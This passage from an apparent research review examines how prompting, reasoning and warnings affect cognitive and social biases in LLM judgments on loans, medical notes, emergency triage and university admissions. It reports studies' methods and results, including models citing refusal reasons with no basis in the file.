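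Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better than any instruction. With both, its average forecast for the Ottawa question was 68.5°F, close to the 68°F it gave with neither. Its answer was similarly close to the original on eight of the 12 questions that used other players' predictions. On the other four, both predictions had moved its answer in the same direction, and showing them together left it well away from the original. A second valuation in a bank's file will therefore cancel the effect of the first only if the two err in opposite directions.

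### Measuring how long the models reasoned

None of these studies varies only the amount of reasoning. Kraishan tried to do this with Malberg and colleagues' management cases, comparing reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with versions that answered directly, and testing the same GPT-5.1 model with reasoning switched on and off.

Kraishan also set reasoning limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Each of the 30 cases had a control and a treatment version, and the five anchoring cases had a third version, making 65 prompts. Kraishan ran each prompt ten times with each of 19 combinations of model and limit, for a total of 12,350 calls.

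A model can use fewer reasoning tokens than the ceiling allows, so Kraishan recorded how many it used in every call. The table gives the averages.

| Reasoning setting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1,188* | 1,074* |
| Ceiling of 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Ceiling of 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Ceiling of 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

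\* The model reasoned anyway, so Kraishan excluded these answers and used the family's direct-answering version instead.

Only Claude's reasoning grew noticeably with the ceiling, and even Claude never came close to using 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest ceiling. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's three ceilings into a general effort setting, so the model produced about the same amount of reasoning under each. A researcher who recorded only the ceilings would have wrongly reported that eight times as much reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1.

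The reasoning models were no less biased than the direct-answering versions. In all four families, their shifts were slightly larger on average. The combined difference was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the increase could be due to chance. Any benefit from reasoning is probably small, because the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, while the direct-answering models' shifts averaged about 0.25.

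No model's shifts reliably shrank as it used more tokens. Claude provides the clearest test, because the model stayed the same while its reasoning increased from zero to several hundred tokens. The size of its shifts hardly changed.

Anchoring persisted in every model, with an average score of 0.163. Anchoring of that size would add about 16 percentage points to the promotion budget in the marketing case. Model averages ranged from 0.11 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 for the direct version of Claude.

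When the models restated the numbers in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell by an average of only 0.015, which would take 1.5 points off the 16-point increase in the budget. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), though a real effect could easily miss it with so few cases. The result is also in some tension with Huang and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 tended to mention the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where it was anchored. Listing all the numbers may put the anchor in context in a way that dwelling on the anchor alone does not, but neither study tested this.

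The experiment's main weakness is that it has only five cases per bias. Its models also date from around 2025, and none averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any case, so much longer reasoning might have different effects. Results for reasoning models were somewhat better in Knipper and colleagues' larger study, where DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

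### Biases that run the other way

Of the effects that Kraishan describes as reversed, framing was the clearest, with an average score of −0.336. Three others also had negative scores in all seven models: loss aversion (−0.586), confirmation bias (−0.139) and escalation of commitment (−0.070), which is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already invested. With only five cases each, none of these three results was statistically reliable. The five loss-aversion cases differed so much that the confidence interval ran from −0.914 to 0.031.

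Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made the models overcorrect for human errors. This is hard to assess because it is unclear how Kraishan calculated the signs. Malberg and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 in the human direction on the full test set from which these framing cases come. Kraishan's result is similar in size but has the opposite sign. Kraishan lists newer models, repeated runs and the small selection of cases as possible reasons for the difference, but cannot tell which matters. Kraishan has released the scored data, so other researchers can check the direction against the models' answers.

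According to Kraishan, a decision-maker who cared only about the average payoff would produce the same reversal on the loss-aversion cases. If so, the two versions of each case differ in something that matters to the decision, and the negative score would reflect reasonable choices rather than a bias in either direction.

Jhang found clearer signs of overcorrection in newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The experiment tested for hindsight bias using 90 short scenarios, each with two possible outcomes. In one conversation, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened, but to set this aside and make a prediction from the situation alone. People who try this usually overestimate the probability.

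GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave probabilities that were too low compared with their own earlier predictions, at both a low and a high reasoning setting. Gemini's estimates were 1.9 points too low at the low setting and 4.0 points too low at the high one. Jhang did not formally test this difference, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning reduced the bias.

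The instruction to ignore the outcome may have caused part of the reversal. Without it, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at the high setting. These effects are small, and Jhang warns that the wording of the question or the models' familiarity with the published test items could also have contributed. Still, a model with this reversed bias would slightly understate how foreseeable a complication had been when a hospital reviewed a past case.

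### Asking for five estimates instead of one

Jhang mainly asked whether a model makes better judgments when it gives several estimates in a single answer. Jhang prompted the model to give five estimates and weight each one by how likely it was. The weights had to add up to 1, and a program then calculated the weighted average.

In one example, Tomasz hikes with a field guide at weekends and records every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate the probability that he drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were:

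| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| **Weighted average** | | **1.925%** |

When asked for a single estimate, the model had answered 2%, so the longer format made almost no difference here. Averaging helps only if the errors partly cancel out, which is less likely when the model writes each number with the earlier ones in its context.

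Jhang published the plan on 22 October 2026, before collecting the main data, and specified the smallest effects that would matter in practice. The main study covered six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Five experiments, with 22,212 answers in total, tested anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction rule and status quo bias. Jhang ran 45 formal tests of the biases and of the effect of the five-estimate format, and 11 confirmed an effect. Only one of these effects, an increase in error, clearly exceeded Jhang's threshold for practical importance.

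That increase came from a simple test of whether the models accept new information. The models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its average error by 10.7 points. One possible reason is that no estimate can exceed 100%, so if the five estimates differ, their average must be below 100%. But this can't fully explain the increase, because the same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

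Asking for five estimates also had mixed effects on anchoring. Random anchors had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 even when they gave a single estimate. This is encouraging, but less so for GPT-6.1 Sol, which could already recall many of the answers. Qwen3-8B was strongly affected. Its single estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low anchor, and asking for five estimates reduced this ratio to 1.32. For gpt-oss-120b, which was barely affected when it gave a single estimate, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.17. An office would therefore need to measure its own model's anchoring to know whether asking for five estimates is likely to reduce or increase it.

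The five-estimate format worked better on the reversed hindsight effect. At the high reasoning setting, it moved Gemini's average deviation from 4.0 points too low to 0.5 points too high. No formal test confirmed that the format affected results on the conjunction rule or status quo bias.

### Problems with a calculable answer

The newer models did very well on base rates, which people often neglect. Jhang's problems gave the figures in a structured form. For example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have a condition, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without it. Then 90 of the 100 people with the condition test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 without it, so the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. All six configurations were close to the right answers when they gave one estimate.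 Asking for five estimates increased the average error of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 1.0 point and that of Qwen3-8B by 0.6.

This success doesn't necessarily carry over to prose, which makes up much of a loan or medical file. In a later exploratory experiment with eight short stories containing similar figures, a hosted version of Qwen3-8B was off by an average of 37.3 percentage points when asked for a single percentage. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was almost always within one point when it completed its answer. So reasoning removes nearly all of the error on some problems.

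A follow-up compared different ways of questioning four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6). The framing problems gave the same rates as either successes or failures. The table shows, in percentage points, the average error on base-rate problems and the average gap between answers to the two framings.

| Request | Base-rate error | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
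| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Step-by-step arithmetic removed all of the framing effect and most of the base-rate error. Asking the model for several estimates reduced the framing gap but made the base-rate answers worse, particularly when the model also had to supply weights. Jhang averaged the same five estimates with and without their weights, and the results differed by less than 0.1 points, so the averaging itself did not cause the worse answers.

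These results are compatible with Kraishan's. A model can convert "one in five fails" into "four in five succeed" and check each step, which shows that the two framings are equivalent. No such calculation determines how much to spend on promotion or whether to admit a borderline applicant. This suggests that a bank could use step-by-step reasoning for a default probability that follows from stated figures, but should not assume that the same reasoning will neutralise an anchor in a judgment about the borrower's character.

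### More capable models that learned new stereotypes

Greater capability can also create biases. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The groups in the game were invented, so the models could not have learned stereotypes about them in training.

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, a Gizmodo news report (Yildirim, 2026), describes a hiring game in which the player assigns candidates from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, to jobs and learns after each decision whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate is equally likely to succeed in every job, but the models came to reserve particular jobs for particular groups, more strongly than human players did. Of the 15 models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 divided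 the groups most sharply. Within a family, the newer and larger models generally showed more bias.

An early failure can have a lasting effect because the player stops collecting evidence about that group. Suppose every candidate has a 70% chance of success as a doctor, and the player tries one candidate from each of four groups. The chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so in about three games out of four at least one group begins with a failure. A player who then hires only from the groups that succeeded will never discover that the others are just as good. A model that chose at random would avoid this mistake. A more capable model detects the pattern in the first few results and acts on it, which is sensible in many tasks but unfair when the pattern is due to chance.

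Wu and colleagues changed the information given to the models, the structure of the game and the explicit instructions, but most of these changes had little effect. Rewarding the models for exploring, which means trying choices with unknown results, reliably reduced the division between groups. In real hiring or lending, exploring would mean that the employer or bank must sometimes choose applicants who look less promising on the evidence so far.

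The game is also much simpler than real hiring, where candidates differ in ability and a file contains more than a group name and a record of past results. The risk it reveals applies mainly to systems that learn from their own decisions. If a bank gives each loan application to a fresh copy of a model, with no record of earlier loans, the model has no past results on which to base such a preference. A system that keeps notes on which borrowers repaid could form one, and its notes would never show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

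## Whether prompt instructions hold on realistic loan, medical and admissions files

A one-line instruction to avoid bias is easy to add, so it would be the obvious remedy if it worked as well on real files as it does in some short test cases. The source of bias in a short case is usually explicit, such as a line stating the applicant's race. In a real file, an address, a doctor's choice of verb or a fee waiver can have the same influence, and the model may need some of these details for the decision.

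In one mortgage experiment, adding a sentence to the prompt closed the approval gap between Black and white applicants. But in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, warnings stopped working once the prompt described a real company, and newer experiments with loan applications and medical notes also give reason to doubt prompt instructions.

### One sentence that closed the approval gap

The mortgage experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real applications from the public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The researchers made six versions of each application, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Each of the 6,000 prompts listed twelve facts, ending with the applicant's race.

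GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical figures. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The model also set interest rates 0.35 points higher on average for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger among applicants with low credit scores, at 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for interest. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a low credit score would pay about $35,700 more over 30 years.

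Bowen and colleagues then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, but the interest rate gap only fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. An auditor who checked only approvals would have missed that Black borrowers were still paying higher rates. A warning to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap.

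A lender would not normally tell the model an applicant's race, so the researchers also replaced the stated race with proxies. Names that most people perceive as Black or white produced gaps of 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest. Comparing the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state produced an interest gap of 0.06 points and an approval gap too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested the warnings only on prompts that stated the applicant's race, which GPT-4 Turbo could largely disregard when told to. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it could also disregard race when a name suggests it.

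All these results concern social bias. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides on the same project, also examined whether race predicted risk. They used 1,000 loans made in 2022, with the borrowers' real credit scores and repayment records. The model's interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar finances did not differ significantly when the prompt omitted race, but Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 percentage points higher when it was included. Black borrowers fell behind on their payments about as often as white borrowers, but this evidence is weak because the estimated difference of 1.1 points had a margin of error of about eight points.

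### Neighbourhoods as a proxy for race

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings against a proxy. The researchers started with home-loan applications that lenders in five states had refused in 2023. Each came from a census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood, where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic or at least 30% were Asian. In a second version of each file, they replaced the tract's share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area with figures for a mostly white tract in the same area. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value stayed the same.

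This produced 8,373 pairs. The researchers accepted a white tract only if its relative income was within 10% of the original's. Small differences in income could remain, so the minority share may not explain every change in the models' answers.

The study tested the pairs on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of them a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted for finance. When the prompt contained no warning, three of the four refused the minority-tract version more often. The table gives the gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, averaged over all the pairs in each state.

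| State | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2,941 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Georgia | 1,209 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Illinois | 1,073 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| New York | 1,218 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Texas | 1,932 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications with a white tract's figures. The gap shows that the neighbourhood affected the model's decisions, but it doesn't show which version the model judged correctly, since lenders had refused all of these applications.

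The researchers then tried three warnings. The legal warning required fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explicit warning said that neighbourhood demographics and other tract characteristics "must not influence your decision or reason codes". The examiner warning told the model that it was a fair-lending examiner and that any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The next table gives the refusal gap under each prompt, with each combination of state and minority group counted equally, however many pairs it has.

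| Warning | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Legal | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Explicit | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The gap shrank in five of the 12 comparisons and grew in the other seven, mostly by less than one point. The only large change came from the explicit warning, which cut Llama 3.1's gap by about half. The same warning barely changed the gap for the finance model, which is built from Llama 3.1.

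Deleting the two lines about the neighbourhood would have worked better than any of the warnings. The two versions would then have been identical, and the gap would have been zero because the researchers set the models to give the same answer to the same prompt. Removing neighbourhood information from a real loan file is harder, since the lender needs the address to value the property.

The two mortgage experiments differ in too many ways to show that warnings work when a prompt states race but fail when it contains a proxy. Agarwal and colleagues used much smaller models and put the warnings in the opening instructions instead of beside the question. They also wrapped every prompt in a format that three of the models had not learned in training, which they acknowledge may have changed how the models responded to the warnings. The proxy, "tract minority population", was one of only eight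 facts in the file rather than hidden in a long document. The file left out the credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete application.

Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests are better evidence that realistic detail can stop a warning from working, because they added the detail without changing the models or warnings. The missing experiment on loans would give one model the same warning with files that state race, files that contain only a proxy for race, and complete files with an address and supporting documents.

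### The same decision for different reasons

A refusal rate doesn't measure what the lender tells the people it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. The reason given to the first group is that their debts are too high for their income, and the reason given to the second is "other". The refusal rates are equal, but only the first group knows what to fix before applying again. US rules require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, partly so that applicants know what to fix.

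Agarwal and colleagues had the models choose from the nine standard reasons for refusing a loan that US lenders report. They then compared the reasons in pairs where the model had refused both versions, so only the neighbourhood differed.

An audit of Mistral's decisions alone would miss large differences in the reasons it gave for refusals. It refused 20.9% of applications from Hispanic tracts in New York, both with the original tract and with a white one substituted. But it gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the original tract and 2.56 with the white one. It included "other" among the reasons in 51.3% of refusals with the original tract (about 40 of 78 applicants) and 7.7% with the white one (about 6 of 78).

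Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. The finance model cited credit history, which the prompt did not contain, for 52.6% of the applicants it refused in Georgia's Black tracts and 45.9% when the file gave a white tract's figures instead. Llama 3.1 cited collateral for 39.7% of the applicants it refused in New York's Hispanic tracts and 25.4% when the file gave the white tract's figures, although the loan was the same fraction of the property's value. A lender might defend citing collateral more often by arguing that the neighbourhood affects how easily it could resell a house, but it could not make a similar argument about credit history.

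The models were not simply repeating the lenders' reasons either. The researchers measured overlap as the number of reasons the model and lender shared, divided by the number of different reasons they gave between them. If the lender cited debts and credit history, and the model cited debts, collateral and "other", the overlap would be one in four, or 0.25. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, the overlap was slightly lower with the original neighbourhood, even though that was the version the lender had seen. Most of the extra reasons were therefore not ones the lender had given.

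Warnings changed the reasons the models gave for refusals as well as their decisions. Without a warning, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority tract in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and minority group. That number rose to 35 with the legal warning and 29 with the examiner warning. The legal warning's instruction to be fair seems to have made Qwen's answers vaguer. Under that warning, Qwen gave fewer reasons when it refused applicants with a Black tract in Illinois than with a white one (4.39 against 5.21), but included "other" far more often (68.1% against 41.7%).

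The explicit warning did better than the paper's general conclusion suggests. It reduced the number of combinations with more "other" reasons from 20 to 15, and the models gave a longer list of reasons for the minority tract in fewer places. But it also made Llama 3.1 cite credit history significantly more often for the minority tract in 10 of 15 combinations. Without a warning, the model had cited credit history about equally for both versions. A lender that looked only at the refusal gap, which fell by half, would miss this change.

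The reasons the model gives the applicant may not describe how it reached the decision. They still matter, because an applicant may spend months correcting a problem that the model inferred from their neighbourhood.

### What a lending trial would have to record

Both mortgage experiments measured social bias, and neither varied an irrelevant number or the wording of the question. A bank could use the same applications to test for cognitive bias by adding the size of an unrelated customer's loan, or by asking the model whether to "approve" some applications and whether to "refuse" others.

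A trial on live applications would need much more data than a paired test. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an automated lender, gives an idea of the records required. It covers 125,345 approved and refused applications for three-year loans, with the terms the lender considered. For funded loans, the data include the lender's profit targets and the borrowers' monthly repayments. The lender could not legally ask about race, so the lending platform estimated it from applicants' names and locations.

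To test a warning, a bank would also have to assign applications at random to a prompt with the warning or one without it. It would need to record why it refused each applicant and whether they applied again. To learn whether its refusals were right, it would have to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

The trial would have to be large, because the gap might be small. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that gaps of one to two percentage points in refusal rates remained after accounting for observable risk factors. Unobserved risk factors explained at least part of those gaps. A trial needs nearly 15,000 applicants in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% refusal rate from an 11% one. Paired tests can find such differences with far fewer files, so it makes sense to run them first.

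### Judgmental language in medical notes

In a medical note, the biasing content can be a single verb. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied stigmatizing language, which expresses doubt about patients, blames them or disparages them. In the neutral note about a man with sickle cell disease, he "still has 10/10 pain". In the stigmatizing version, he "is insisting" that his pain is "still a 10".

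The researchers wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. For each condition, they wrote one neutral note and 14 versions with one to 21 stigmatizing phrases. They combined each of the 15 notes with 128 sets of personal details, such as name, age, gender and race. This gave 1,920 prompts per condition, which they tested on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

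Each prompt offered four treatments. The least intensive scored 0, the two in the middle scored 50 and the most intensive scored 100. For the patient in pain, these were a non-opioid painkiller, a moderate dose of either of two opioids, and a larger dose of the stronger opioid. If a model chose the larger dose for all 128 patients after the neutral note, but a moderate dose for 32 of them after the stigmatizing note, its average score would fall from 100 to 87.5.

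Stigmatizing language shifted all nine models' decisions towards less intensive treatment. A single phrase changed decisions significantly, and the shift grew as the researchers added more phrases. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, where no objective test can confirm the patient's account. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their decisions most and GLM-5 least. The patients' race, gender and other personal details influenced decisions far less than the language did.

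The result is therefore mainly a framing effect, a cognitive bias, but differences in the facts may explain part of it. Huang and colleagues describe the clinical facts as identical, yet some substitutions change more than the tone. In one note the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and in the other he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might reasonably prescribe an opioid differently after reading the second. But expressions of doubt affected treatment most, and many of them, such as "claims" and "insists", add no clinical fact.

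The score also treats more intensive care as better, although a patient may not need both a scan and a referral to a surgeon. It measures how much the language changed the decision, but doesn't show which decision was right.

### Why rewriting the note did worse than reasoning

The researchers tested two remedies on the model with the largest shift in each condition. They first raised the model's reasoning setting to high or maximum. This reduced the shift but didn't remove it, and it helped less as the number of phrases increased. When Gemini assessed the patient with cirrhosis, the benefit almost disappeared with the most phrases.

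The second remedy was a form of self-help with more detailed instructions for rewriting the note. The instructions defined the three kinds of stigmatizing language and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This remedy worked less well than reasoning alone.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise much of the stigmatizing language but still responded to it. That is plausible given the research described in George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026), in which models showed promise at finding such language but their performance depended heavily on model size, the prompt, the randomness setting and the type of note.

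The rewriting instructions may also have made full success impossible. The neutral sickle-cell note explains that the man had trouble getting to an appointment because he now has to push his wheelchair three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the journey but does not give it as the reason, and reports only that he "no-showed". A model that is not allowed to add interpretations can change this to "did not attend", but it cannot restore the explanation. Self-help worked on GPT-4's admissions prompts because the loaded question could be made neutral without adding information.

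The researchers did not combine the two remedies, so more reasoning might have improved the rewriting. A hospital could also use the rewritten note to prompt staff to check the original, instead of passing the rewritten version straight to the model that recommends treatment.

The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to patients. After reading stigmatizing notes, all nine models gave less favourable answers about liking, respecting and believing the patient, and neither remedy helped much. These answers are not evidence that the models hold such attitudes.

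Personal details had little direct effect in this experiment, but a framing effect can still produce social bias. An analysis of more than 13 million clinical notes, reported in Medical Economics, found that clinicians recorded doubt about the sincerity or competence of Black patients more often than of white patients. A model that responded to words that signal doubt, such as "claims", would therefore treat Black patients worse on average, even if it ignored race or race were deleted from the file.

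### Checking decisions against what happened to patients

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a different experiment, in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real emergency records. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival at one of two American hospitals, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. The models had to choose whom to see first, and the researchers could check each choice against what happened. When given neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance.

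The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. When the researchers put the same information in stigmatizing rather than neutral words, the rate of harmful reversals rose every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, which is a framing effect. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

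Such a test avoids the main weakness of the treatment score in *Artificial Intolerance*. The researchers knew which patient would deteriorate, so moving that patient down the queue was a mistake. They made 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail, and the results varied considerably between models. Jarrett recommends testing each system against real outcomes before use.

A hospital could add a warning to half of these tests and see whether the warning prevents the reversals without making the model worse at identifying urgent cases. A field trial would then have to measure how long patients waited, how many deteriorated while waiting and how often staff overruled the model. The hospital should compare these results between patients whose notes contain stigmatizing language and patients whose notes don't, because an overall average could hide harm to a small group.

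### Quick and explained decisions in admissions

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) examines how models weigh signs of poverty in university admissions. Real applications are confidential, so the researchers generated 30,000 synthetic profiles that reproduced known relationships, such as the tendency of richer students to score higher on the SAT, an American entrance test. Each profile included grades, test scores, activities and four clues to the family's circumstances: postcode, type of school, eligibility for an application fee waiver, and whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend university.

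Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the profiles for 60 real American institutions. In the main experiment, they answered only "admit" or "reject". Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone. For the other three models, the table shows how much each feature multiplied the odds of admission when the prompt gave only a range for the institution's acceptance rate. The last column shows the effect of moving up one of the five levels of academic performance.

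| Model | First in family | Fee waiver | One level higher academically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.75 | 2.04 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.30 | 1.86 | 2.45 |

An applicant with a 10% chance of being admitted by Qwen would have about a 53% chance if they were the first in their family to attend, but only about a 21% chance if they were instead one academic level higher. The models slightly preferred applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, but these effects were much smaller.

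Whether this difference in treatment by social background is a social bias depends on the university's policy. Many American universities deliberately consider hardship when they assess an applicant's achievements. Such a university would still want to decide for itself how much weight to give hardship, and the weight Qwen gives it differs from Gemma's by a factor of more than five.

In the second experiment, the models had to justify each decision in up to five sentences. The researchers used a tenth of the original sample, or about 240,000 prompts, which brought the total for the two experiments to about five million. Llama began to admit plausible numbers of applicants, while Gemma and Mistral admitted fewer than before and Qwen slightly more. Asking for an explanation also changed how the models treated poorer applicants.

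In the statistical results of *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, the effects of fee waivers and of being first in the family to attend university generally became weaker with explanations, but kept the same direction. The abstract states that explanations amplify the preference for disadvantaged applicants, which fits the reversed decisions better. Models were more likely to reverse a rejection for a poor applicant than for a rich one, and most withdrew offers more often from richer applicants. A university that looked only at these reversals could overestimate how much the explanations increased the overall preference.

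The preference was fairly visible in the explanations. Of the 60,000 that GPT-4o mini classified, 66.8% mentioned whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college, 43.9% mentioned the fee waiver, and only 5.1% mentioned the postcode. These rates roughly match the size of each feature's effect on decisions. In the hiring tests, by contrast, explanations never mentioned the race or gender that had changed the outcome. The researchers caution that a written explanation may not reflect how the model decided.

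The admissions experiment contains less evidence about cognitive bias. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and used three wordings of the request, but only to keep order and wording from distorting the main results. They also tested the effect of stating an institution's exact acceptance rate. For institutions that accept 30% to 50% of applicants, this cut Gemma's admission rate from 74.2% to 33.3% and raised Qwen's from 39.1% to 45.9%. The acceptance rate is a base rate that a model should use, so these changes are not anchoring errors.

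The researchers did not test a warning against bias, and their profiles had no essays or reference letters, which might contain much of the biasing content in a real application. A university could begin a field trial by running old applications through the model with and without a warning, and comparing its advice with the committee's original decisions. During the trial, committee members should record a decision before they see the model's advice. The university should also randomize the order of the applications and the wording of the closing question, and track the grades of the students it admits. For rejected applicants, it would need results from the universities they attended instead.
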